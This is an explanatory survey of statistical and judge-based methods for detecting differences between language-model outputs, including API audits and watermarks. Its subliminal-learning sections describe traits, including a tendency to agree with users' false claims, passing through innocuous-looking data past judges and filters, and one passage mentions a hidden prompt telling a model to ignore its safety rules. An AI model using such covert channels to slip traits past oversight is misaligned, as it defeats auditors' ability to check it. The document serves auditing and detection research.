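Refusals can produce a significant result even when all other answers are indistinguishable. If the old version refuses 2 percent of prompts and the new one 8 percent, a classifier that recognises refusals can reach 53 percent accuracy, which would be easy to distinguish from chance with several thousand test outputs. Reporting the refusal rates separately and repeating the test on prompts that both versions answered is clearer. Removing only the refusals would leave the two sets with different prompts.

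Some clues come from the way the tester collected the outputs:

- Truncation: if one condition ran with a lower limit on length, its longest answers stop in mid-sentence. A classifier trained only on the last few words of each answer will reveal this, and the remedy is to generate the outputs again with equal limits.
- Duplicates: a service may store an answer and return it many times. If copies end up in both the training and the test half, the classifier can simply memorise them. The tester should search for identical and nearly identical texts across prompts, and keep one copy or put all copies in the same half.
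- Date and servers: if all the old outputs come from March and all the new ones from September, the classifier may pick up dates mentioned in the answers or a change in the provider's system. Sending requests to both versions in random order during the same period prevents this.

If the old version is still available, the tester can check for the last problem more generally by collecting two sets of outputs from that one version, separated in the same way as the real sets, and training a classifier to tell them apart. Accuracy above chance means something other than the version differs. If the old version is gone and its outputs all came from one day, no statistical test can separate the effect of the version from the effect of the day.

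When the conditions are two groups of users, the main danger is that the groups send different mixes of prompts. If one group asks more about medicine, a classifier can tell the groups apart by the medical words in the answers, even if the model treats both groups alike. To check for this, the tester can train a classifier on the prompts alone. If it beats chance, the best remedy is to send the same prompts under both conditions.

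When the prompts can't be matched between groups, the tester can give more weight to answers whose prompts are underrepresented in one group. *General Frameworks for Conditional Two-Sample Testing* (2024) develops a classifier test of this kind, which checks whether the answers differ after accounting for the prompts. The weights are estimates, and the paper sets aside a larger share of the data for learning them. Weighting can't help with prompts that only one group sends.

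### When a classifier misses a real difference

The simplest reason for a classifier to miss a real difference is too little training data. In the example with 25 features, a classifier trained on 20 outputs per condition would be correct about 53 percent of the time, although 60 percent is possible. With 100 test outputs, it would give a significant result only about 15 percent of the time. To check for this problem, the tester can train on a quarter, then half, then all of the training data. If accuracy on held-out outputs is still rising when all the data is used, more data would probably improve the classifier.

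A classifier may fail to tell the conditions apart because its input lacks the necessary information. One that receives only sentence length and word counts can't detect a change in factual accuracy. Even one that reads the whole answer may miss the change if it doesn't receive the prompt, since "Canberra" is the right answer to a question about Australia's capital but not Canada's. Including the prompt is safe only if both conditions had the same prompts, because otherwise the classifier could tell them apart by the prompts alone.

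A classifier trained on one kind of task may fail on another because the outputs changed in a different way. Suppose a new version gives shorter medical answers but adds more comments to its computer code. A classifier trained on the medical answers could perform at chance on code, even though the code has changed too. The tester therefore has to train and test the classifier on the kinds of prompts that the claim is about. Holding out one whole subject at a time for testing shows whether the same clues work across subjects.

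### The computational Turing test

*Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences Between Human and AI Language* (Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues, 2025) used classifiers to measure how closely nine open models could imitate people on social media. Its methods also apply to comparing two conditions of one model, but its accuracies don't, because the study compared human writing with model writing.

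The models wrote one-sentence replies to posts on X, Bluesky and Reddit in the style of particular users. For each model, the researchers mixed its replies with an equal number of human messages and trained a classifier based on BERT, an older language model that researchers often adapt for classifying text. They measured accuracy on messages not used in training and averaged it over three runs.

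When the prompt included a description of the user, accuracy was at least 85 percent for every model on every platform. Even with 200 held-out messages, that would be about ten standard errors above chance. This accuracy also implies a total variation distance of at least about 0.7 between the human and model messages.

The researchers then tried to make the replies harder to detect. Adding examples of the user's own writing lowered the classifier's accuracy by about 2 to 6 points, and adding relevant earlier posts lowered it by another 2 to 10. Further training on users' replies had mixed effects and made some models easier to detect. With the best combination for each model, accuracy was mostly between 75 and 85 percent for models not trained to follow instructions. Having each model write 20 replies and picking the one that a second classifier scored as most human typically lowered accuracy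 by another 5 to 10 points. Pagan and colleagues report an overall range of 70 to 80 percent, and no method brought accuracy down to 50 percent.

Part of this accuracy may come from differences in topic, because the researchers drew the human messages at random from a separate part of the data instead of using people's replies to the same posts. The models also had to write a single sentence, while people could write as much as they liked. The researchers used the real replies to the same posts to compare meaning, so they could also have trained a classifier on matched pairs. They describe keeping each user's messages together only for the second classifier, which picked replies.

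The study also doesn't show how much two of its settings differ. A model's replies under two prompts might both be 80 percent distinguishable from human messages, whether the two sets are nearly identical or very different. To compare the settings, a tester would have to train a classifier to tell the two sets of replies apart.

### Finding out what has changed

A classifier like BERT may be highly accurate without showing how the conditions differ. Pagan and colleagues therefore also trained a random forest, a classifier that combines the votes of many decision trees, on measured features such as word count, emoji, sentiment and toxicity. With a random forest, researchers can measure how much each feature contributed to the classifications.

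Toxicity was among the most important features for nearly all models on all three platforms. Hashtags and emoji mattered most on X, while word count and average word length were more important on Bluesky and Reddit. After the researchers improved the replies, average word length became the most important feature on all three platforms. A feature can move up the ranking when others stop being useful, so the gap in word length may not have grown.

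Importance scores also don't show the direction of a difference, so the tester still has to compare the feature's average in each condition. When two features are correlated, such as word count and character count, they may split the importance, or one may get most of it. Retraining the classifier without either feature shows how much they contribute together.

The tester can also read the outputs with the most extreme scores. Kübler and colleagues recommend this because an output with a very high or very low score is much more likely under one condition than the other. In a comparison of two versions, the tester might find that the 20 highest-scoring outputs all open with an apology, and then test on new outputs whether one version does this more often.

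Pagan and colleagues also compared human and model messages on 194 categories of vocabulary, such as affection, optimism and politics. They corrected for the number of comparisons by limiting the expected share of false findings among the significant results. Before the improvements, all nine models differed from people in many categories, especially on Reddit. Afterwards, only three models differed significantly from people in any category on X. The BERT classifier could still tell the models' messages on X from human ones, so at least some of the remaining differences were in features that these categories don't measure.

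## Using a language model as the judge

A language-model judge can describe how two sets of outputs differ, whereas a trained classifier may show only that they do. The judge also needs no labelled outputs, only an instruction such as "rate the warmth of this answer from 1 to 10". But because it isn't trained to tell the two sets apart, it mainly detects differences that the instruction names or that a model can describe. If a new version uses "however" 5 percent more often, a classifier with enough data may detect the change, but a judge reading one answer at a time will almost certainly miss it.

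Besides scoring, comparing and classifying outputs, a judge can propose how two samples differ. It costs much less than a human rater, so it can rate tens of thousands of outputs. Extra judgements average out random errors, but if the judge favours a feature that is more common in one condition's outputs, extra judgements only make a wrong result look more certain.

### Position, length and style

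Some judges favour an answer because of where it appears. Suppose a judge picks the first answer in 20 percent of comparisons whatever it contains, and otherwise prefers the new version 56 percent of the time. If the new version always comes second, it wins only 45 percent of comparisons and looks worse than the old one. Randomising the order raises its share to 54.8 percent, which correctly puts it ahead, but the test then needs about 850 judgements for 80 percent power, compared with 545 if the judge had no position bias. Showing every pair in both orders reveals how often the judge changes its choice.

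Randomising the order of the answers doesn't correct a judge's preference for longer ones. Suppose a judge's scores rise by 0.1 standard deviations for each standard deviation of extra length, and the new version's answers are half a standard deviation longer. The new version will then score higher by d = 0.05 even if its answers are no better, and this difference will usually be significant in a test with 6,280 outputs per condition. A tester can check for this bias by padding some answers with repetition and seeing whether their scores rise.

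Judges may also prefer text in their own style. A tester who uses the old version of a model to compare it with the new one may therefore be measuring how much the new version resembles the old. A judge from another developer is safer. If two judges from different developers disagree about which version is better, the tester needs human ratings to decide.

The size of each bias depends on the judge, the instruction and the outputs, so a tester has to measure it again for each new comparison. The tester also has to use the same version of the same judge for both conditions, because models use rating scales differently. In *DHP Benchmark*, Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2025) replaced some of the names in news summaries with fictional ones and had five models score both versions. All five gave the altered summaries lower scores, but Llama 3, Mistral and Qwen went from high scores to moderate ones,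 while GPT-4 Turbo and Vicuna went from moderate scores to much lower ones.

### Testing a judge on damaged text

That experiment illustrates the idea behind the benchmark, whose full name is Discernment of Hierarchical Perturbation. If a judge can't detect damage that a tester added deliberately, its failure to find a difference between two versions is weak evidence that they are the same. The benchmark covers summaries, story endings, answers to questions and translations, with 100 texts from each of six datasets.

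1. The researchers damage each text in several ways. They delete characters, add typing errors, insert grammatical mistakes or fictional names, and shuffle or repeat sentences. Minor damage to a news summary might remove 10 characters from an average of 340, and major damage 50.
2. The judge scores the original and the damaged text separately for qualities such as coherence and fluency.
3. A Wilcoxon signed-rank test compares the two scores for each text. It ranks the differences by size and checks whether the originals score higher more often, and by more, than chance would explain.
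4. A formula combines the p-values for the different qualities into one. In one version, ten experts' votes on which quality each kind of damage should affect determine the weights.
5. The combined p-value becomes a discernment score, D = log(p) ÷ log(0.05).

A p-value of 0.05 gives a D of 1, and 0.0025 gives a D of 2. The unweighted formula, as printed in the paper, is lenient, because four p-values of 0.2 combine to 0.05. The weighted version doesn't have this problem.

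Most judges had an average D above 1, but on summaries of scientific articles, every judge except GPT-4 Turbo fell below 1 for at least one kind of damage. GPT-4 Turbo did best on nearly every task, and the researchers also recommend Llama3-70B and Vicuna1.5-13B among the open models. Models with fewer than 8 billion parameters were especially unreliable on summaries and translations. Larger models usually did better, but Qwen1.5-4B beat a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on translation. Llama3-8B often noticed that a translation was damaged but lowered its score for the wrong quality.

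Newer models have replaced all of these, so the rankings matter less than the method. D also depends on the number of texts, so a judge that scores below 1 may still be able to detect the damage. A judge with a D of 0.78 on 100 texts would score about 1.8 on 400 texts with the same sensitivity.

Typing errors and invented names are also much cruder than the differences between two versions of a model, since both versions usually write clean text. A tester can adapt the method by damaging outputs in the way that matters for the comparison. To find out whether a judge would notice a loss of accuracy, for example, the tester could change one fact in 5 percent of the old version's answers and check whether the judge's average score falls.

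### Deciding whether a judge can replace people

In *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025) propose comparing a language model judge with at least three people on 50 to 100 examples. The test sets aside one person at a time and measures whether the judge or that person agrees more closely with the others.

For each example, it calculates how closely the judge's label matches the remaining people's labels, and does the same for the person set aside. It then finds the share of examples on which the judge did at least as well as the person, and the share on which the person did at least as well as the judge. Both shares include ties. The judge wins against that person if its share is significantly higher than

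the person's share − ε

The allowance ε reflects the lower cost of using a model. After a correction for the number of people, the judge passes if it beats at least half of them, such as two out of three.

The result depends heavily on ε. Suppose the judge and one person tie on 70 of 100 examples, the judge does better on 14 and the person does better on 16. The judge's share is 84 percent and the person's is 86. The judge doesn't win if ε is 0.1, where the p-value is about 0.07, but it wins if ε is 0.2, where the p-value is below 0.001. The tester therefore has to choose ε before seeing the results.

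Calderon and colleagues tested six models as judges on ten datasets. In one dataset, three experts compared conversations with different language models and agreed with one another only 66 percent of the time, so a model can disagree with some experts and still judge as well as a person. Proprietary models such as GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 did better than open ones and passed the test on eight datasets. Giving the judge labelled examples improved its performance on most datasets, but asking it to reason step by step didn't bring a similar benefit.

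A judge that passes a check against human labels can still bias a comparison between two conditions. Suppose it agrees with people on all of the old version's answers but wrongly marks 4 percent of the new version's answers as correct, perhaps because the new version sounds more confident. The judge is right on 98 percent of answers overall, yet it makes the new version look 4 percentage points more accurate than it is. The human-labelled examples should therefore include outputs from both conditions, and the tester should compare the judge's errors between them. With only 50 examples from each, a 4-point bias would produce about two errors, so ruling it out takes a much larger sample.

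### Looking for differences between groups of users

*First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, 2024), an early large-scale use of language-model judges, compared ChatGPT's answers to users with different names. OpenAI researchers took the first message of a stored conversation and had the model answer it again as if the user had another name. Only the name in the request changed, so the groups couldn't differ in what they asked.

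A language model then read pairs of answers and decided whether the difference matched a harmful stereotype. For example, when one request mentioned "ECE", ChatGPT sometimes suggested education projects and sometimes engineering ones. A pair in which a woman gets education projects and a man gets engineering ones fits a stereotype, but it could also occur by chance. The researchers therefore subtracted the rate of reverse stereotypes from the rate of stereotypes.

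On random English prompts, the judge found harmful gender stereotypes in fewer than 0.1 percent of pairs. The rates were higher for some tasks. GPT-3.5 Turbo averaged above 2 percent when users asked for a story, while the other models stayed below 1 percent on every task. The researchers found no significant differences in answer quality by gender or race.

The researchers needed an automated judge because these rates are so low. If 0.2 percent of pairs fitted a stereotype and 0.1 percent fitted its reverse, a study would need about 23,500 pairs to detect the difference with 80 percent power.

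The researchers compared the judge's decisions with ratings from a diverse group of people. The two correlated strongly for gender stereotypes and more weakly, though still significantly, for racial stereotypes, so the low rates for race are less certain. The method also gave a plausible result for models that had not yet gone through reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards preferred answers. Their gender bias was roughly 3 to 12 times as large as that of the finished models.

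They also used the judge to look for differences nobody had specified. It proposed features such as "uses simpler language", merged similar ones, labelled a large set of conversations for each feature and assessed whether any significant difference might be harmful. People agreed less with these labels. For some features, the judge was consistent with itself but reported differences that human raters did not see. The judge may still have been right about the text, but its findings don't show what users would notice.

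### Proposing differences and testing them

*Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues, 2026) turns open-ended comparison of a model before and after a change into a formal test.

1. Group the prompts by topic and have both versions answer them.
2. Divide the prompts in each group into two sets, keeping all answers to a prompt together, as in a classifier test.
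3. Show a language model about 20 pairs of answers from the first set and ask how the versions differ.
4. Give a second model this description and one answer at a time from the other set, without revealing which version wrote it. The model scores from 0 to 100 how well the answer fits the description of one version or the other.
5. Use a rank test (Mann–Whitney) to check whether the scores separate the versions, and correct for the number of descriptions.

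The split matters because a model that reads 20 pairs of answers can nearly always find a difference, even if the two versions are identical. Suppose it checks 50 independent features, each present in half of all answers. There is a 98 percent chance that at least one feature will show a gap of six or more answers, such as appearing in 13 of one version's answers and 7 of the other's. New answers wouldn't show the same gap except by luck.

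The correction matters because testing each of the 135 descriptions at the 5 percent level would give about seven false findings if the versions were identical. Pope and colleagues used the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and finds the last one that is no greater than 0.05 × k/135, where k is its position in the list. It accepts the description with that p-value and all those with smaller p-values. On average, at most 5 percent of the accepted descriptions should be false. The procedure misses fewer real differences than a Bonferroni correction, which would accept a description only if its p-value were below about 0.0004.

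They first tested the method on differences they created by telling Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite to adopt one of 36 personas. Nearly every description passed, with an average AUC of 0.94. About 65 percent of the topic groups produced a description that matched the persona, but descriptions that didn't match still averaged 0.90 because they usually mentioned something related. A description that passes the test therefore helps to separate the versions, but parts of it may be wrong.

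They then studied three real changes, using statements about personality and values (Persona), the openings of encyclopedia-style texts (BOLD), and questions that invite common misconceptions (TruthfulQA). The table shows how many descriptions passed, on average over three runs, and their average AUC.

| Change to the model | Persona (135 descriptions) | BOLD (50) | TruthfulQA (15) |
|---|---|---|---|
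| Training on another model's reasoning | 108 (0.74) | 25 (0.70) | 13 (0.71) |
| Editing ten facts | 41 (0.63) | 37 (0.71) | 13 (0.71) |
| Removing knowledge of Harry Potter | 0 | 10 (0.59) | 0.7 (0.58) |

The edited model often drifted towards Albania, Belarus and the Soviet Union in response to unrelated prompts. This was probably a side effect of one of the ten edits, which concerned Tirana, Albania's capital. A conventional test that compared only the probabilities of "yes" and "no" on the Persona statements had shown almost no change.

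In the Harry Potter results, the first model proposed 135 differences on the Persona prompts, but none passed the held-out test. On BOLD, ten descriptions passed, mostly because the changed model gave vaguer or less accurate answers. A tester who used only the Persona prompts might have concluded that the change had no side effects.

Even on suitable prompts, the method can miss small differences. The weakest descriptions to pass had an AUC of about 0.57, which corresponds to a d of 0.25 if the second model's scores follow bell curves. The method also can't validate a difference that the first model doesn't propose.

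### Subliminal learning

In subliminal learning, a model can learn from a difference that judges fail to detect. Alex Cloud and colleagues discovered it in 2025 and published their results in *Nature* in 2026. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) describes a typical experiment.

1. The researchers give a model a system prompt such as "You love cats." This model is the teacher.
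2. They ask it for something unrelated, usually to continue a sequence of numbers, and filter out any answer that refers to the trait.
3. They train the original model, without the system prompt, on 10,000 of the remaining answers. The result is the student.
4. They ask the student 50 questions such as "What is your favorite animal?"

The student often names cats much more frequently than the original model did, although the lists it was trained on contain only numbers. The experiment compares lists from one model with and without a system prompt.

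*Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (Hadley and Gultepe, 2026) reports that Cloud and colleagues failed to detect the trait in the data with either outside model judges or in-context learning, which means placing examples from the data in a model's prompt instead of training on them.

Filtering the data with a judge doesn't reliably remove the trait either. In *Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation*, Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026) filtered their data with fixed rules and with GPT-4.1. Their tasks used numbers, lists of names and minerals, summaries of news stories, and written reasoning. In every task, at least some animal preferences still reached the student. With summaries, a preference for whales transferred almost completely and one for giraffes not at all.

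Judges probably fail because the connection between cats and particular numbers has no meaning outside the model. Hadley and Gultepe added the same random noise to the weights (the values a model learns in training) of both teacher and student. If the connection depended on meaning, the noise should have weakened it. Instead, the student's change in preference became 1.9 times as large in Gemma and 1.3 times as large in Llama. This suggests that the trait reaches the numbers through accidental links in the weights. The student shares those links because it starts from the same model, but an outside judge generally doesn't. This explanation may be incomplete, since other researchers have found transfer between different models when the training questions cover many subjects.

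### Finding the trait with the model itself

The model that wrote the data can reveal what a judge misses, much as a secret key reveals a watermark. Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, asked which system prompt makes the data most probable. For any candidate prompt s, a standard measure of how badly the model predicts the data is, on average,

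loss(s) = randomness of the teacher's answers + KL(teacher, model with prompt s)

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one distribution is from another and is zero only if they are identical. The first term doesn't depend on s, so the teacher's own prompt gives the lowest possible loss.

In experiments with Qwen2.5-7B, the average loss was 0.410 with the teacher's prompt and 0.523 with no prompt. If these are averages per token (a word or part of a word, but here often a single digit), a list of 40 tokens is typically about 90 times as probable with the prompt as without it. Someone with the model and the exact prompt could therefore often tell from a single list whether the teacher had been given the prompt, even though the lists look random to a judge.

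An auditor doesn't know the prompt and can't try every possible text. The researchers' method, SALVE, first replaces the prompt with 128 adjustable vectors and tunes them to make the data as probable as possible. It then asks the model to repeat its system prompt and builds the reply sentence by sentence, keeping the versions with the lowest loss. The recovered prompt named the right animal in 18 of 20 runs. GPT-5.4-mini, given examples from the data and the scores of its earlier attempts, proposed prompts such as "You are a strict numeric puzzle solver" and did not name the animal in any of 20 runs.

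SALVE also recovered traits from data that didn't change the student's preferences. Training a student and asking about its favourite animal can therefore miss a signal in the data. To measure false alarms, an auditor should also run SALVE on lists from the original model and check whether it reports an animal.

Egan and colleagues look for the trait in the changes that training makes to the weights. They train the original model separately on several kinds of data from the same teacher. The trait should change the weights in much the same way each time, while the changes needed for each task should vary. Their method, STIFLE, divides the average change in each direction by its variance to find the most consistent direction. Removing this direction suppressed preferences for owls and butterflies without harming performance on the tasks. A very large change along it made the model mention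 the animal even when asked questions such as "What is the capital of France?", so an auditor could identify the trait without knowing it beforehand. But the researchers tested only one model, and they gave the teacher the same system prompt for every task, which favours a method that relies on consistency.

Training a model several times is expensive. *From Data to Behavior* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tries to predict the effect without any training. Its method runs the data through the original model, averages the model's internal activations (the numbers it computes at each layer), and adds a multiple of this average to the activations while the model answers questions about its preferences. The table shows how often Qwen3-14B named each target.

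| Target | Before training | After training | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panda | 13.4% | 30.0% | 25.8% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 98.4% | 22.0% |
| United Kingdom | 5.4% | 11.2% | 13.0% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 3.4% | 83.0% |

A keyword filter and a GPT-4o judge predicted no effect in any of these cases. The new method predicted the right direction for three targets, though it greatly underestimated the change for Reagan. It was wrong about New York, but training on ordinary data also lowered that preference, to 0.8 percent. The researchers tried several multiples and reported the best result, but an auditor wouldn't know which multiple was best. Hadley and Gultepe, using different models and a different analysis, found no sign of the trait in activations before training. They did find a sign of it in the gradients, which indicate how training would change the model, but only when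 they had created the preference by altering the teacher's activations directly.

An auditor can also test the student for the wrong trait. Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, measured how much training raised the probability of 30 possible answers in each category. In 75 percent of 900 cases, some other answer gained more than the teacher's own trait. A teacher that preferred emerald, for example, could raise the student's preference for green more than for emerald. The effect can also depend on the system prompt. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) found that copying internal activations from a student into a model with a different system prompt could recreate a preference that was otherwise absent. An auditor should therefore test for related traits and use the system prompt used in training.

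In *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning*, Madl (2026) argues that no single audit will work for every trait. In a small image-recognition network, comparing the student's first training step with the direction in which the teacher had moved predicted transfer almost perfectly, but this check wasn't reliable for language models. When Madl removed a company's name from the training signal, the student still gave the name an average probability of 0.40 on new prompts, about 2,500 times the original level, because related words carried the preference. Scanning the finished student for unusually probable words could detect this preference. A tendency to agree with users' false claims reached the student at about 63 percent of its strength in the teacher, and four different audits failed to detect it in two families of models.

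## Testing for changes in word choice that no reader would notice

Suppose an old version of a model uses "however" once every 500 words and a new version uses it 5 percent more often. A 300-word answer contains the word 0.6 times on average from the old version and 0.63 times from the new one, so no reader would notice. A tester who counts the word would need about 3.2 million words, or nearly 11,000 answers, from each version to detect the change with 80 percent power.

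A change to a model usually shifts the probabilities of many words at once, and a test that combines these shifts needs far fewer answers than a test of a single word. The number of answers needed also depends on what the tester has besides samples, such as a local copy of the model, the random numbers used to choose each word, or a secret key.

### With samples only

Companies that run a published model for paying customers can save money by quantizing it, which means storing its weights with fewer bits. The customers would see only slightly different text. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, describe a way to check for such changes. The tester collects answers to the same prompts from the service and from a trusted copy of the model, then calculates the maximum mean discrepancy:

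MMD = average similarity within A + average similarity within B − 2 × average similarity between A and B

The formula compares only answers to the same prompt and leaves out each answer's similarity to itself. If A and B have the same distribution, answers are as similar between the two sets as within them, so the MMD is zero on average. Ghosh and colleagues' separability measure is similar but uses only the higher of the two within-set similarities.

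The measure of similarity is called a kernel. Gao and colleagues mainly used the Hamming kernel, which counts the positions at which two answers have the same token. Suppose that two versions each complete the sentence "The film ..." three times:

| Version A | Version B |
|---|---|
| was very good | was quite slow |
| was very long | seemed quite slow |
| seemed very long | was quite good |

Within each version, the three pairs of answers match at two, two and one positions, an average of 1.67. The nine pairs that take one answer from each version have six matches in total, an average of 0.67. The MMD is therefore 1.67 + 1.67 − 2 × 0.67, or 2.0.

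A permutation test shows whether 2.0 is unusually high. There are ten ways to divide six answers into two groups of three. The true division gives the highest MMD, and the next highest is 0.89. The p-value is therefore 0.1, the lowest possible with ten divisions, so three answers per version can't give a significant result however different the versions are. With four answers per version there are 35 divisions, and the p-value can be as low as 0.03.

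The kernel determines which differences the test can detect. The strictest kernel counts two answers as similar only if they are identical. With enough data it can detect any difference, but two 50-token answers are almost never identical, so with a small sample it usually finds nothing. A kernel that records only whether each answer is correct will detect only changes in accuracy.

The Hamming kernel works well with small samples because it counts partial matches, but it compares each position separately. Suppose version A writes "was good" and "seemed bad" equally often, and version B writes "was bad" and "seemed good" equally often. Two answers share one word on average, whether or not they come from the same version. The MMD is therefore zero, even though the two versions never give the same answer.

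Gao and colleagues tested the method on five open models that they had quantized to 4 or 8 bits, reduced to 16-bit weights, or watermarked. The prompts were 25 short passages from Wikipedia in five languages, and each model continued them for up to 50 tokens. With 250 answers from each version, an average of 10 per prompt, the median power across these changes was 77.4 percent.

The test was much worse at telling 16-bit weights from the original full-precision ones. Gao and colleagues suggest that the Hamming kernel doesn't capture the difference. There may also be very little difference to capture, since 16 bits preserve the weights far more precisely than 4 or 8.

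The test also detected further training, with power above 50 percent after one pass through 1,000 examples. This was true even when the training examples were computer code and the test prompts came from Wikipedia, so a tester may be able to detect a change to a model without knowing its subject.

### An audit of commercial services

In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues applied the test to 31 services from nine companies, each offering one of four Llama models. They flagged 11. They accepted both full-precision and 16-bit weights as genuine, so they flagged a service only if it differed from both. Each test cost at most a dollar.

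Perplexity's services failed every test. In the paper's example, all three of Perplexity's answers to one prompt name the same publisher and year, while the genuine model's three answers differ more, which suggests that Perplexity's version was less varied. Perplexity's output for the smallest Llama 3 model differed from the genuine model's about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo's did.

A flagged service isn't necessarily a worse one. On a coding test, the MMD between two services explained only about 39 percent of the variation in their accuracy gap. Liang co-founded Together AI, one of the nine companies, and all of its services passed. The paper discloses this and adds that the company did not see the results before publication.

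### With a local copy of the model

A tester who can run the genuine model can also calculate how probable each word of an answer is. The test in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) uses these probabilities.

1. Send each of 100 prompts to the service once.
2. Have the local copy answer each prompt 100 times.
3. Score every answer with the local copy. At each position, the local copy ranks all possible tokens from most to least probable. The score is the average logarithm of the ranks of the tokens that the answer contains, so an answer made up entirely of first choices scores 0.
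4. For each prompt, find the share of local answers that score lower than the service's answer, breaking ties at random.
5. Test whether the 100 shares are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

If the service runs the genuine model, its answer is equally likely to rank anywhere among the local ones. If quantization has damaged the model, its answers will probably contain more tokens that are unlikely under the original, and the shares will tend towards 1. If the service has lowered the temperature, the shares will tend towards 0.

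The Cramér–von Mises test, used in the last step, sorts the shares, compares each with its value in an even spread, and adds up the squared gaps. With four prompts, the even spread is 0.125, 0.375, 0.625 and 0.875. Shares of 0.1, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.9 give a total of 0.0025. Shares of 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.95 give 0.59, and a total that large would occur by chance less than 5 percent of the time.

Ranking the answers separately for each prompt is important. Zhu and colleagues also tried pooling the scores from all prompts and comparing the two pools, but this hardly ever detected a 4-bit version of Google's Gemma model. Scores probably vary so much from prompt to prompt that pooling hides a small shift.

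Like the Hamming kernel, this score misses some changes. If a changed model picks different words but their ranks keep the same distribution, the shares will still be even.

Zhu and colleagues compared the rank-based test with the MMD test by giving each 100 requests and limiting answers to 30 tokens. The MMD test needs several answers to each prompt, so it used ten prompts ten times each. They also considered services that use the altered model for only a share of requests, and averaged each test's power over every share from 0 to 100 percent. A test that can't detect anything would average about 5 percent, its false alarm rate.

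| Altered model | Rank-based test | MMD test |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, 4-bit | 64% | 63% |
| Mistral, 4-bit | 59% | 50% |
| Gemma, 4-bit | 39% | 21% |
| Llama, 8-bit | 13% | 16% |
| Mistral, 8-bit | 5% | 9% |
| Gemma, 8-bit | 5% | 4% |

The rank-based test was better than the MMD test at detecting the 4-bit models, though only slightly for Llama, and neither test could reliably detect the 8-bit ones. But on programming tasks, the rank-based test's average power for 4-bit Gemma fell from 39 to 14 percent, below the MMD test's 17 percent. Both tests were much better at detecting a hidden system prompt that told the model to ignore its safety rules, each with an average power of at least 75 percent.

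Using each prompt only once also makes the test harder for a dishonest provider to recognise. A provider that saw the same prompt ten times could answer it with the genuine model. Zhu and colleagues did not test their method against a provider that knew exactly how it worked.

The disadvantage is that the tester has to generate 10,000 answers locally. Customers of a company that keeps its weights private can't do this, but the company's developers can use the method to compare two versions of a model.

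### Later audits

Zhu and colleagues also applied both tests to a few commercial services. They detected differences in Llama models from two companies, Nebius and Novita, in more than 94 percent of trials. For a Mistral model from Hugging Face, the MMD test detected a difference in every trial, but the rank-based test did so in only 19 percent.

The cause was a missing space at the start of each answer from Hugging Face's service, which moved every later character by one position. The Hamming kernel then found matches only by coincidence. After Zhu and colleagues restored the space, the MMD test reported a difference in 21 percent of trials. The missing space was a real difference between the outputs, but few users would care about it.

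Even when the researchers ran the genuine model on a different graphics chip, the MMD test gave a positive result in 8 to 14 percent of trials and the rank-based test in 6 to 9 percent. These rates are above the 5 percent expected by chance at the significance level used, so either the chip slightly changes the output or the tests raise too many false alarms. Before accusing a provider, a tester should run the same test on a second trusted copy of the model.

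In another 2025 check, the Chinese company Moonshot AI compared how different companies' copies of its open model, Kimi K2, used external tools. Some copies were only 61 to 72 percent similar to Moonshot's own, according to *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025). These audits cover different models and use different measures, so they don't show whether the 2024 rate of 11 in 31 has risen or fallen.

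### With the random seed as well

Comparing two models is difficult mostly because their word choice is random. A computer calculates its random numbers from a starting value called a seed, so anyone who knows the seed can reproduce them. Karvonen and colleagues use the seed to remove most of the randomness from the comparison.

Many systems choose each token by adding a random number to every candidate's score and taking the highest total. Suppose "grey" scores 2.0 and "overcast" 1.8, and the seed gives them random numbers of 0.3 and 0.9. The totals are 2.3 and 2.7, so the model should write "overcast". The tester records a gap of 0.4 if the service's answer has "grey" at that position, and zero if it has "overcast".

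DiFR ("divergence from reference") averages these gaps over many tokens, after capping the largest so that a single odd token can't dominate. The tester only needs to run the service's answer through the local copy once and calculate what the copy would have chosen at each position, without generating any new text.

Even a genuine model won't match perfectly, because computers round numbers and the result depends on the order of the calculations, which can change with the chip or the server's load. Karvonen and colleagues cite an experiment in which a model given the same prompt 1,000 times at a temperature of zero produced 80 different answers. In their own tests, though, more than 98 percent of tokens matched. Most rounding errors should matter only when two totals are almost equal.

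DiFR needed only 300 tokens of output to distinguish 4-bit models from genuine ones with an AUC above 0.999. If the average gaps follow bell curves, a test with a 5 percent false alarm rate would detect more than 99 percent of the altered models. The tests that Zhu and colleagues compared used up to 3,000 tokens and were far less reliable, although their averages include services that altered only some answers. The experiments also used different models, so it is uncertain exactly how many fewer tokens DiFR needs.

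Giving two versions of a model the same prompts removes the variation between prompts. Using the same seed also removes almost all of the variation between answers to one prompt, so even a tiny change in the model's probabilities becomes detectable.

DiFR works only if the provider uses a known seed and method of choosing words. For an open model, a tester can avoid this requirement by requesting answers at a temperature of zero, where the seed doesn't matter. Karvonen and colleagues checked several companies' Llama services this way.

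A second version of DiFR is even faster but requires the provider to send extra data. It compares compressed copies of the model's internal activations and needs only two tokens to detect 4-bit quantization. The activations don't show how the provider chose the words, so a dishonest provider could write any text, run it through the genuine model and send the resulting activations.

### With a secret key

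A watermark also relies on reproducible random numbers, but only someone with a secret key can calculate them. The key and the last few words of the text determine the numbers used to choose the next word. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) gives the example of a sentence that begins "The weather today was cold and", where "overcast" and "grey" would both fit, so the key can determine which one is used.

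Anthropic uses a version of SynthID-Text, which Google DeepMind published in *Nature* in 2024. SynthID-Text chooses each word through a tournament. It draws two candidates at random according to the model's probabilities, and they may be the same word. The key gives every word a value of 0 or 1, which changes with the preceding words. The candidate with the higher value wins, and ties are broken at random.

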